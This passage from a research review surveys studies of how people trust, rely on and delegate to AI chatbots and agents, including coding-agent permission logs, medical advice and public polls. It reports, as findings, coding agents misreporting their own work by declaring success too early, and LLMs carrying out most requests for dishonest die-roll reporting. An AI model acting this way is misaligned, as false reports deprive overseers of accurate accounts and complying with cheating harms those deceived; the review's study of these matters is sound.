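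Trained doctors also accept some wrong advice. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment, they did so even though they had made their own diagnoses before seeing the AI's.

Bean and co-workers gave members of the public ten medical scenarios and asked them to identify the condition and decide what to do about it, with or without an LLM. Blanchard and colleagues report that people with an LLM did worse than the LLM alone, and no better than people who used whatever resources they normally would. Copying the LLM's answers to the full scenarios would have raised the LLM users' scores, so overreliance on wrong answers cannot explain the whole result. People failed to get the right answer from the LLM during the conversation, or failed to use it. For example, someone who asks about a headache but forgets to mention her stiff neck may receive sensible advice about the wrong illness.

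### Signs of overreliance during a task

Checking someone's final answer can show that they relied on an error, but too late to prevent it. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for warning signs of overreliance in people's mouse and keyboard activity. They recorded 77 people recruited from two universities as they used an LLM to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip. They planted plausible errors in the LLM's responses and checked which ones ended up in people's final work.

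People who let few errors through tended to read the task carefully at the start and to edit text after pasting it. People who let many through often skipped the instructions, copied whole sections and kept returning to the LLM's responses. Some of them hesitated and asked the LLM a follow-up question, but still accepted the false claim. Asking the same model again is a poor way to check its answer, yet anyone counting follow-up questions would mistake it for scrutiny.

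One of these signs holds almost by definition, since anyone who pastes a whole section also pastes any error in it. The tasks also encouraged copying, because Liu and colleagues told participants to use the LLM and set time limits that were hard to meet without one. In an office, a program that detected heavy copying would flag some people who had good reason to copy, such as someone pasting a recipe she had already checked. The patterns are still useful to a designer who wants to interrupt only some users, because every other remedy in this section slows careful and careless users alike.

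### Relying on a chatbot without trusting it

In several of these experiments, people's reliance changed but their trust did not. Clarifying questions made people accept more responses without raising their general trust, and doubt expressed in the first person made them agree with the system less often without changing their beliefs about it. In the flood-barrier experiment, people who said they knew more about AI considered the assistant less competent but were more likely to follow it. Yazan and colleagues offer two explanations but tested neither. These people may have overrated their ability to judge the assistant's arguments, or they may have used the arguments they found convincing despite their low opinion of the assistant.

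Convenience is another reason people use chatbots they do not trust, according to the eight students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* One admitted, "I use it way more than I probably should". The study was small and relied on the students' own accounts of their habits. It shows that some people use a chatbot for convenience despite distrusting it, but not how common this is.

Convenience does not always lead to reliance, though. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* compared a chat interface with a dashboard among 134 industrial decision-makers. The chat interface reduced mental workload and saved time on the simpler tasks, but it did not consistently improve accuracy, and people did not prefer it as the sole basis for later decisions. Managers may rely on a chatbot less than students do because they can quickly check a chart, while a student working late at night may have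 nobody else to ask.

### Partly wrong answers and long conversations

Blanchard and colleagues add two steps between trust and reliance, which the older vocabulary links directly. A person may become sceptical of an answer, and may then try to verify it, successfully or not. Most studies record only whether the person relied on the answer, so they cannot show which step failed.

The experiment on clarifying questions suggests that people who suspect an error often don't check for it. At the end, the researchers pointed out each planted error and asked people whether they had noticed it. People who said they had noticed the specific error had accepted the faulty paragraph only 24% of the time. Those who said they had only suspected a problem had accepted it 90% of the time, nearly as often as those who had noticed nothing (92%). Some of the reported suspicion may be hindsight, since people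 like to think they were not completely fooled, but if it was real, it had almost no effect on whether they accepted the paragraph.

A person can also reject part of a long answer and still rely on an error in another part. Without clarifying questions, people in the same experiment accepted 39% of the faulty responses unchanged but 57% of the faulty paragraphs. The 18-point difference comes from cases where they asked for a change elsewhere in the response and left the error in place. A researcher who counted every request for a change as a rejection would have recorded these people as resisting bad advice.

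Conversations make scoring harder still, because each answer affects the next question. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers often cannot trace a mistake in the final work to the exchange that caused it. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a traveller that a museum is open on Tuesdays. She then asks it for a train that arrives on Tuesday morning, a restaurant near the museum and a walk for the afternoon. These three answers are correct, and she is right to accept them. Scoring each answer separately would show appropriate reliance on three of the four, even though she used all four to plan a trip to a closed museum.

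## Experiments on delegating tasks to AI agents

A traveller who asks a chatbot to find a train still has to buy the ticket herself, so she has another chance to notice a wrong date. An AI agent with her card details can buy the ticket for her. She has then delegated the authority to act as well as the search, and if the ticket is non-refundable, noticing a mistake afterwards won't get her money back.

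People who delegate a task to an agent must also choose how much control to keep. A traveller booking a train could let the agent search but buy the ticket herself, let it buy once she has approved the train, let it buy anything under £50, or leave everything to it. All four arrangements could end with the same ticket, so researchers cannot identify the arrangement from the result alone. Instead, they ask people which arrangement they want, or give them an agent and record how they use it.

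### Four factors in deciding what to delegate

In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) proposed that four factors explain which tasks people will hand to AI. Motivation is how much a person enjoys or values doing the task. Difficulty covers the effort and skill it takes, including creativity and social skill. Risk covers the likelihood and consequences of failure, and whether someone would have to answer for it. Trust covers the AI's ability, whether it will protect the person's interests, and whether the person needs it to explain itself.

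Nearly 1,000 people in the United States each rated one of 100 tasks on these factors. Half imagined doing the task themselves, and half imagined asking an expert to do it. They then chose between no AI, a person leading with help from AI, AI leading with help from a person, and AI alone. The most popular choice was a person leading with help from AI, and no task had an average answer closest to AI alone.

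Trust had the strongest relationship with willingness to delegate. Belief in the AI's ability correlated with willingness at .52 for people's own tasks and .59 for experts' tasks. These correlations are less informative because the questions overlap. Someone who agrees that she trusts the AI "to reliably complete the task" has already partly said whether she would delegate it.

Risk and motivation had no statistically significant relationship with delegation after Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of tests they ran. Risk may still matter, since its correlations for experts' tasks were all in the expected direction, though small (−.11 to −.14). Motivation also seemed to matter in some cases. People thought reading a bedtime story to their child was less risky than scheduling a business meeting, but they wanted much less AI involvement in the story. Only about five people rated each task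 in each half of the survey, so such comparisons are suggestive at most.

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults how much of each of nine everyday tasks they would want an AI system to do if it could do the whole task. Of the 2,601 answers, 15.0% were "the entire amount" and 16.0% were "none". People wanted the most automation for travel and the least for mental health. Trust was again the strongest predictor, and concern about privacy made no detectable difference once the analysis included the other factors.

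Some participants wrote about keeping the final say. One wanted an agent that arranges appointments to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues concluded that people often prefer this kind of bounded autonomy, but they counted only 8.8% of the written answers as explicitly asking for approval, review or a final decision. Other participants may have taken that control for granted.

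### How much control people keep when they trust an AI

Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) measured both trust and delegation in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*. Their 56 participants, mostly computer science students, each watched seven short videos of everyday activities. After each video they answered a question, such as what someone did after holding a blanket, and then saw an answer that the researchers presented as an AI's. Participants rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4 and said what they would do with a similar video in future.

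In 58.7% of the 392 trials, participants would use the AI but check its output. They would refuse its help in 29.1% and delegate fully in 12.2%. Their choices varied with trust as follows:

| Trust rating | Trials | Refuse | Use and check | Delegate fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 53 | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| 2 | 122 | 46% | 52% | 2% |
| 3 | 153 | 17% | 71% | 12% |
| 4 | 64 | 0% | 58% | 42% |

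Trust and delegation had a correlation of .52. When a participant's trust was one point above her own average, her odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times higher. But participants still kept control in 79.3% of the trials with a trust rating of 3 or 4, either by checking or by refusing.

The 79.3% figure depends on counting a rating of 3 as high trust, and it drops to 58% among trials with the top rating alone. The table is still good evidence that trust and delegation differ. Participants with low or middling trust almost never delegated fully, while many with high trust chose to check anyway.

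However, participants did not actually delegate anything, and saying that they would check took no effort. Their odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation also rose by about 22% with each successive video, even at the same level of trust. At that rate, the odds would more than triple between the first video and the seventh. Chiatti and colleagues could not tell whether the rise came from learning, growing comfort or fatigue.

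### What people do when they have an agent

In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) tested whether people use an AI agent less for risky tasks, such as deleting records, than for safer ones, such as looking them up. Fifty students used a website for managing posts and user accounts, and could do each of 16 tasks by hand or ask an AI assistant to do it. Another 23 had no assistant.

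The students sent the assistant 0.39 messages per task when they had to delete something or look something up, and 0.25 when they had to change a record, but the differences were not statistically significant. Differences between students accounted for about half of the variation in use. Some gave the assistant many tasks and others hardly any, even in the group told to rely on it as much as possible.

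This result does not show that people ignore risk. Deleting a record from a website built for an experiment does little harm, and the message count doesn't show whether students worded their deletion requests more carefully or checked the results more closely. Dizon and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an LLM agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight and making a credit card payment. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers studied how people's involvement in each stage affected the outcome. Being involved helped people repair imperfect plans and fix errors, but it also took a lot of mental effort and made them less confident in their decisions. In some tasks, people made the plan worse.

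Involvement also did not align people's trust with how well the tasks turned out. He and colleagues suggest this was because the agent's plans looked plausible even when wrong. A traveller who reads "1. Find the cheapest direct flight. 2. Pay with the saved card" may approve this sensible-looking plan without noticing that the saved card has expired.

### Regret after an agent acts

In *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer and can read files, run commands and send messages. They rated five tasks from 1 to 5:

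| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that coursework is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students commented that the agent had sent the email without asking them first, though most thought the email was adequate or good. *Assistant or Actor?* calls this "delegation regret", which means regretting an agent's action even though the agent did it competently. In a milder case, involving the schedule, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them.

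The task was to send the email, so strictly speaking the agent had not exceeded its instructions. One student admitted telling it to send the email, but still wanted "a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions". An instruction can therefore leave unclear how much the agent may do without further approval. "Email my professor" may mean "write it and send it" or "write it and show me before you send it".

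The study attributes the students' reaction to the email being irreversible and visible to someone else, not to high stakes. Its evidence is that the coursework check had higher stakes but did not make students want the agent to ask first. In that task, though, the agent only told students which file to submit and they submitted it themselves, so their reaction may have depended on whether the agent acted or only advised. Students also considered the email the least successful result, and their disappointment with the draft could explain why they wanted a preview. Everyone did the tasks in the same order. The email also went to a test account, which may have made the regret weaker than it would be in real life.

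### One dangerous command among routine requests

An agent that asked for approval before sending anything would have satisfied these students. But approval protects people only if they read what they are approving. Anthropic, an AI company, makes the coding agent Claude Code, which can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which most people let a dangerous request through.

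The experiment used 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on code in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester decided. In all, 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. The share who stopped it was about 17% when it appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

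The decline resembles the complacency that appeared after about 20 minutes in Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's simulated cockpit. In both experiments, people had other work to do and little reason to distrust the automation. But the cockpit automation failed repeatedly without any alert, whereas the coding agent failed once and stopped to ask for permission. A permission request is more like an alarm that is nearly always false, which people also learn to ignore.

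About five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so complacency that builds up over a session cannot be the main explanation. If the approval rate had stayed at its early level, about 179 testers would have stopped the command instead of 143. Many testers may already have been in the habit of approving such requests, or may have read the command without understanding it. The data show only whether testers approved the command, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations.

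Some testers may also have judged that reading the requests was not worth the trouble. If reading a request properly takes 10 seconds and one in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who reads them all spends nearly three hours for each dangerous request she finds. That is worth it for a developer who could lose a month's work, but not for a tester who has nothing of her own in the environment.

The 13.6% may therefore understate how careful developers are with their own projects, but the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. Even if developers rejected such commands three times as often, they would still approve about 59% of them.

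The decline over a session is less certain than the overall rate. Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous command at random, or how many testers saw it after 50 requests. If the testers who saw it late were mostly people who clicked through requests quickly, their haste could explain the decline. The company also published the study to support replacing most permission requests in its own product with an automated check.

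### Delegating for reasons other than trust

People may also delegate a task because it is tedious, or because they would rather not be the one who does it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied the second possibility with a game in which people saw ten die rolls and reported the results. They earned one cent per reported point, so they could make more money by lying.

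When people reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. Others had a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they gave it instructions:

- About 75% were honest when they had to state what the machine should report for each number on the die.
- About 50% were honest when they chose example data for training the machine.
- About 15% were honest when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

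Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions let people profit from a lie without stating it explicitly. Part of the drop in honesty might come from the scoring, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would usually count as a cheat. But the main results also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead.

Doubts about the machine's competence cannot easily explain these differences, since every version offered people an honest option. But the differences concern only what people asked the machine to do. In a second experiment, people could also choose whether to use the machine or report the rolls themselves. The researchers had predicted that more people would delegate when the instructions could be vague, but about half did so whichever method they had. The experiment therefore shows that the chance to cheat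 discreetly affects what people delegate, but not that it makes them delegate.

When participants could choose an agent based on its past reports, they preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine. This may be trust in Lee and See's sense, because the participants expected the agent to help them achieve a goal, but it is not trust in the agent's honesty.

The choice between a person and a machine also matters because a person may refuse. In later experiments with written instructions, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though they lost money by refusing. LLMs carried out roughly 60% to 95%. The models tested included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, and current models may behave differently.

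### When the LLM has to decide how far to rely

Agents increasingly work with people and other agents, so they too have to decide when to accept a partner's work. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested seven LLMs in 324 simulated scenarios, each with three decisions about whether to rely on an imperfect partner, check its work, help it or use a safeguard. The scenarios specified how the partner behaved and the cost of each option, so the researchers could calculate which choice had the lowest expected cost and grade the models' strategies rather than the outcomes.

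The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made all three choices correctly in 96.9% of scenarios, and the worst, Qwen3.8 27B, in 56.5%. A common mistake was checking too much. A check is worthwhile only if its result might change a later decision and the expected saving exceeds the price. In one scenario, a check cost 0.30 and saved 0.046 on average, but six of the seven models bought it. In 32 scenarios where it was best not to check, Claude Sonnet 5 checked in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. More than half of the models' needless checks would have been useless even if free.

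Gemini and Sonnet also bought too much protection. When a partner had succeeded, they replaced the ordinary contract with one that tied payment to performance. When it had failed, they chose a guaranteed contract, although the performance contract would have been cheaper overall. Like Ana with the parcel reader, they responded to the partner's record but relied on the partner too little throughout.

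Sonnet was much worse at learning about a partner by giving it work. In one scenario, a model could follow one adviser's route or reserve the routes of two advisers. Reserving both had a slightly lower expected cost at first (1.837 against 1.860), but a success then showed only that at least one route had worked. Following one adviser showed whether that adviser was good, which lowered the expected cost of all three decisions from 9.28 to 8.68. Sonnet chose the option that was better in the long run in only 1 of 15 such scenarios. In seven closely matched scenarios where it could pay for an explicit audit instead, it did so every time.

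Better information about the partner did not reliably help the models. When Chu and Huang gave them the exact probabilities that the evidence implied, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones.

The models had explicit rules and prices and the testers had neither, so the models' excessive checking is hard to compare with the testers' seemingly opposite behaviour. Each scenario also ended after three decisions, so the experiment doesn't show whether an LLM would check less after approving fifty harmless requests in a row.

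## Records of real use: what people accept, check and interrupt

The testers who approved dangerous commands were not risking their own code, and most of the experiments described so far lasted no more than a few hours. Records of people doing their own work avoid both problems. They can cover millions of decisions made over many months by people who have to live with the results.

Logs also have gaps. Suppose an agent asks permission to delete a folder, and its user clicks "yes" after two seconds. The log records her answer and when she gave it, but not whether she trusted the agent, knew the folder held only temporary files, or never read the request. Often it doesn't show whether "yes" was the right answer either, so researchers cannot calculate most scores for appropriate reliance. People also choose how to use the product, so those who use it differently may already have differed in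 other ways.

### How people reply to a chatbot's answers

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* analysed 489,283 chatbot answers, each together with the user's next message. They came from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that people had shared publicly, and WildChat, whose contributors had agreed to have their ChatGPT conversations recorded. An LLM sorted the users' replies into four groups.

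| Label | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting | Carries on without visibly questioning the answer | "Which train should I take?" |
| Checking | Asks for evidence, reasons or confirmation | "Are you sure?" |
| Challenging | Says the answer is wrong or offers another | "Its website says it's closed on Tuesdays" |
| Not qualifying | Doesn't engage with a claim that could be checked | "Write me a poem" |

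About three quarters of the replies qualified, and 28.7% of those checked or challenged the answer, which the study calls scrutiny. The labels seem fairly accurate, since a human reviewer agreed with 81% to 92% of them, depending on the group.

The figure could understate how often people check answers. If a traveller confirms a museum's opening hours on its website and then asks about trains, the transcript shows only that she accepted the answer. The figure could also overstate how vigilant people are, because a programmer whose code crashes will complain without having looked for errors. The rate of scrutiny was very high in 14.0% of conversations where people asked for technical help, compared with 5.2% of those where they asked for help with writing.

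The sample also leaves out every answer that got no reply, including the last one in each conversation, which may be the one the user acts on. The 28.7% is therefore the share of replies that visibly question an answer, not the share of answers that people check.

In the same study, phrases that appeal to research, experts or reports appeared in 31.9% of the qualifying chatbot answers, but a written-out web address appeared in only 1.33%. About a third of the phrases in a small sample were false matches. If that rate holds across all the answers, about 21% appealed to authority, which is still 16 times the share with a web address.

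Users may have seen more links than this suggests, because the saved records can omit sources that appeared on the screen. Perplexity, a search service built around cited sources, had web addresses in only 0.5% of its recorded answers. The comparison is better evidence that appeals to authority and links were almost unrelated (the correlation was .03).

Expressions of uncertainty were only weakly related to checking. The ratio of checking to accepting was about 10% higher after answers that contained one than after other answers. First-person expressions of doubt had a clearer effect in the medical search experiment described earlier, but people there checked by searching the internet, which these transcripts would not show.

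### Two readings of the same approval records

Coding agents leave a fuller record of supervision, because users approve actions and can stop the agent while it works. By default, Claude Code asked for permission before each action when Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined its use. People could instead switch on full auto-approval, which lets every action through. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. (A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next.)

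Anthropic favors the interpretation that experienced users supervise by exception, meaning they let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The main evidence is the rise in interruptions. Another possible reading is that the agent's successes have made these users complacent, but then they should interrupt less.

But the averages don't show whether the people who auto-approve are also the people who interrupt. Here are two sets of invented rates that both produce the reported averages, if all sessions have the same number of turns:

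| | Interruptions with manual approval | Interruptions with auto-approval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| New users, 20% auto-approval | 1% | 21% | 5% |
| Experienced users, first possibility | 1% | 21% | 9% |
| Experienced users, second possibility | 13% | 3% | 9% |

Under the first possibility, people who auto-approve watch the agent closely. They cannot stop an action by refusing permission, so they interrupt it instead, and interruptions rise only because more people use that mode. Under the second, experienced users who auto-approve rarely step in, and most interruptions come from those who don't auto-approve. Separate interruption rates for the two modes would distinguish these possibilities.

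People also interrupt agents for reasons other than catching a mistake. When Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing information or a correction (32%). In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

Experienced users may differ from new ones in other ways. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have favoured auto-approval from the start. Anthropic acknowledges that they may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

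*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent collection of logs, gives some support to each reading. It contains almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish them. In under 20% of sessions at the start, and over 50% eight months later, an agent wrote more than 99% of the code that developers kept. Interruptions of Claude Code stayed at roughly 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. Developers also objected to its work after about 46% of prompts, whether or not they had left all the coding to it.

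This counts against the idea that people who hand over all the coding stop paying attention. But when the agent wrote nearly everything, a scanning program still found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all the code themselves. Delegation may not explain the whole difference, because the agent may have worked on riskier kinds of program. Still, developers could plausibly object to a misplaced button and miss an unsafe database query, because only the button is visible when they try the program.

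Supervision by exception works only if people find out when something has gone wrong. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 coding sessions, some from Baumann's collection, and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to what an agent had done. In 22.6% of these, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by declaring success too early. A developer who waits for the agent to report a problem would miss such cases. The study could count only misreports that developers noticed and mentioned, because it had no record of developers who silently corrected the code.

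### Why people question plans more than commands

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for permission to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

A 97% approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. If 999 of 1,000 requests are harmless, someone who judges each one correctly will approve 99.9% of them. The experiment with 1,053 testers is stronger evidence that people miss dangerous requests, because the researchers knew which command was dangerous.

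*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey in which 130 of 203 developers said they often approved an agent's requests without reading them closely, for at least one of seven types of action. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were not significantly less likely to do this, so it is not only generally careless people who do it.

At the reported rates, users reject about one in 33 permission requests, but one in every two or three plans. Reading plans is therefore useful far more often. Rejecting a plan also prevents more wasted work, since a plan may cover an hour of work and a request only one command.

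The two kinds of rejection probably also mean different things. People often have their own ideas about what a program should do, and they may reject a plan that would have worked because they want something else. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimated that users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. A 39% rejection rate shows that users have opinions about plans, but not that they catch faulty ones. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people approved faulty plans that looked plausible.

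Reviewing a plan cannot replace checking the commands, because a good plan can contain a dangerous step. "Remove the old test files" sounds sensible, but the command for it may specify the wrong folder.

According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. The company also compared manual approval with auto mode, an automated check that it was promoting as a replacement. Full auto-approval has no such check. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

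This comparison uses sessions with real consequences, but only those the safety system flagged. If the system raises more false alarms about auto mode, a smaller share of flagged auto-mode sessions will involve harm, even if harm is equally common in both modes. Users also chose their mode, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

### Drug alerts and partly automated cars

Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, examined 157,483 software warnings about prescriptions from three years of outpatient care in Boston. Clinicians overrode 52.6% of them. Most studies of logs don't assess whether people were right, but these researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and considered about 53% of them appropriate.

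The results for two types of alert show how little an override rate reveals without that second step:

| Alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's allergies | 77% | 92% | about 6 |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for patient's kidneys | 78% | 12% | about 69 |

Clinicians overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts equally often. They were usually right to dismiss the allergy alerts, perhaps because many patients had already taken the drug safely, but usually wrong to dismiss the kidney alerts. A hospital that looked only at override rates would miss this difference and might switch off both.

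Cameras in cars can record what drivers do while they are supposed to be supervising the automation. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, lent cars to 20 volunteers for a month. Ten drove a Volvo that could stay in its lane and adjust its speed but still needed the driver's attention. By the end of the month, these drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement while using the system as they had been at the start. These signs included taking both hands off the wheel and using a phone.

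The change occurred in the same drivers, so differences between new and experienced users cannot explain it, though they might explain the Claude Code figures. However, ten drivers are a small sample, and a month of uneventful driving does not show how often the system would have needed help, so their reduced monitoring was not necessarily complacency. Crash investigations give more direct evidence of complacency, but only for cases that ended badly.

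### Colonoscopy after routine use of AI

All of these records concern people who still have their aid. Some evidence about what happens without it comes from doctors who use a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious areas on their screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The date of each examination determined whether the AI was on or off. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. If the two groups of patients were otherwise alike, the doctors missed every adenoma in about one additional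 patient in 17 after the introduction.

The later group of patients was slightly younger and included more men. Age and sex affect how likely a patient is to have an adenoma, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that other differences between patients, seasonal variation or a longer trend could still explain the fall. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the fall may have involved mainly less serious growths.

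Budzyń and colleagues describe the possible effect as deskilling, but the doctors may instead have searched less carefully. They had an average of nearly 28 years of experience and probably did not forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. A doctor used to the AI marking suspicious areas might take an unmarked screen as a sign that all is well even when the AI is off, which would be reliance in the narrow sense.

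A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They recorded how often doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
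|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, their results, adjusted for differences between patients, were about the same as before they had it, so they had neither learned from it nor lost skill. The experienced doctors, who are the better comparison with the Polish group, did not detectably benefit from the AI or get worse after losing it, perhaps because they had never come to rely on it.

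The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. The Polish study counted adenomas of any size, so if doctors found fewer very small ones, its figure would fall but the Norwegian one would not. The Norwegian doctors also gave up the AI for a whole phase of the trial, while the Polish doctors had it on some days and not on others. Switching back and forth may have made it easier for the Polish doctors to forget that they were searching without it.

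## Surveys of the public and of workers

Unlike usage logs, polls of random samples include people who avoid AI. They can also track opinion across a whole country for years. But most polls ask one or two questions, usually about AI in general, instead of using a validated scale. The answers show what people think of a technology, its makers or its effect on society, but seldom whether someone would act on a chatbot's advice about a tax return.

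### What the question names

In September 2026, the pollster Quinnipiac asked Americans, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of those asked, 38% said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned (Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked respondents to its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) how much they trusted "the output from AI tools or AI agents" in their work. Only 12% said they did not trust it for most work tasks.

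Quinnipiac asked about systems that don't exist yet, while Stack Overflow asked about output that many respondents had probably used that day. A programmer could therefore be very concerned about future systems and still trust her coding assistant.

These polls also questioned different people, so the wording cannot explain the whole difference. The Pew Research Center made a fairer comparison in June 2026 by asking the same 3,488 US adults both general and specific questions. About the growing use of AI in daily life, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. But Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) report in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* that these adults were generally open to AI doing administrative and medical tasks if a human reviewed its work. They were most receptive to AI translating for patients and least receptive to AI deciding insurance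 claims. For tasks like diagnosis and treatment, 60% were uncomfortable with AI and 30% were comfortable.

People can also use "AI" to mean the companies that make it. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) describes widespread dislike of AI companies and their leaders, and regular use of AI for questions about health and budgeting.

The answers a poll offers also affect its results. Pew offered a middle option, which 37% took, and concerned people outnumbered excited ones by nearly six to one. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55% said harm and 34% said good, a ratio of only 1.6 to one. If Pew's middle group had been forced to choose and split evenly, its ratio would have been about 2.6 to one. More Americans were negative than positive in every poll that Roser compared, but the size of Pew's ratio partly reflects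 the middle option.

### Four large surveys

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a project of the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, is the broadest survey. The best regular source on AI use at work in the United States is the *Artificial Intelligence* tracker from the polling company Gallup.

| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Answers |
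|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | Over 48,000 people in 47 countries, November 2024 to January 2025 | Willingness to trust AI systems | 46% willing |
| Pew, in Roser | 3,488 US adults, June 2026 | Growing use of AI in daily life | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited |
| Gallup | US employees, August 2026 | How often they use AI at work | 53% at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, 16% daily |
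| Stack Overflow | 14,304 developers, 2026 | Trust in the output of AI tools at work | 7% trust it even for important decisions, 12% distrust it for most tasks |

Only one of these questions is about the output of tools that respondents use. The Melbourne question is about willingness, which is closer to Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's definition of trust than to Lee and See's. Pew's question does not mention trust, and Gallup's is about behaviour.

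Pew and Gallup recruit their panels at random, whereas anyone can take Stack Overflow's survey. Our World in Data warns that the survey's respondents are not a random sample of developers. Enthusiasts and people with a grievance may be more eager than others to answer.

### More use, less enthusiasm

AI use has grown quickly. The share of US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year was 21% in 2023 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), 45% in August 2025 (Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises*), and 53% a year later. Outside work, Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 65% of US adults had used an LLM in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Daily use of chatbots rose from 6% to 11% in two years (AP-NORC, 2026). The 65% and 11% figures can both be right, since many people use a chatbot on some days and not others.

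Meanwhile, opinions of AI have worsened. When Pew first asked its question in 2021, only about twice as many Americans were concerned as excited. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that 29% of developers trust the accuracy of AI, down from 40% in earlier years.

Changes in the questions may account for part of both declines. Pew's 2021 question began with a short definition that mentioned recognising speech and pictures, which are fairly unthreatening examples. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) says that a neutral answer added in 2025 redistributed the responses about trust. Among people learning to code, high trust in AI's accuracy rose from 4.2% in 2024 to 6.1% in 2025, while moderate trust fell from 44.9% to 31.3%. One would expect this pattern if lukewarm respondents moved to the neutral answer.

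But the new neutral option can't explain why unfavourable views of AI tools rose from 6.4% to 20.4% among all Stack Overflow respondents in the same year, because adding it gave nobody a reason to choose an unfavourable answer.

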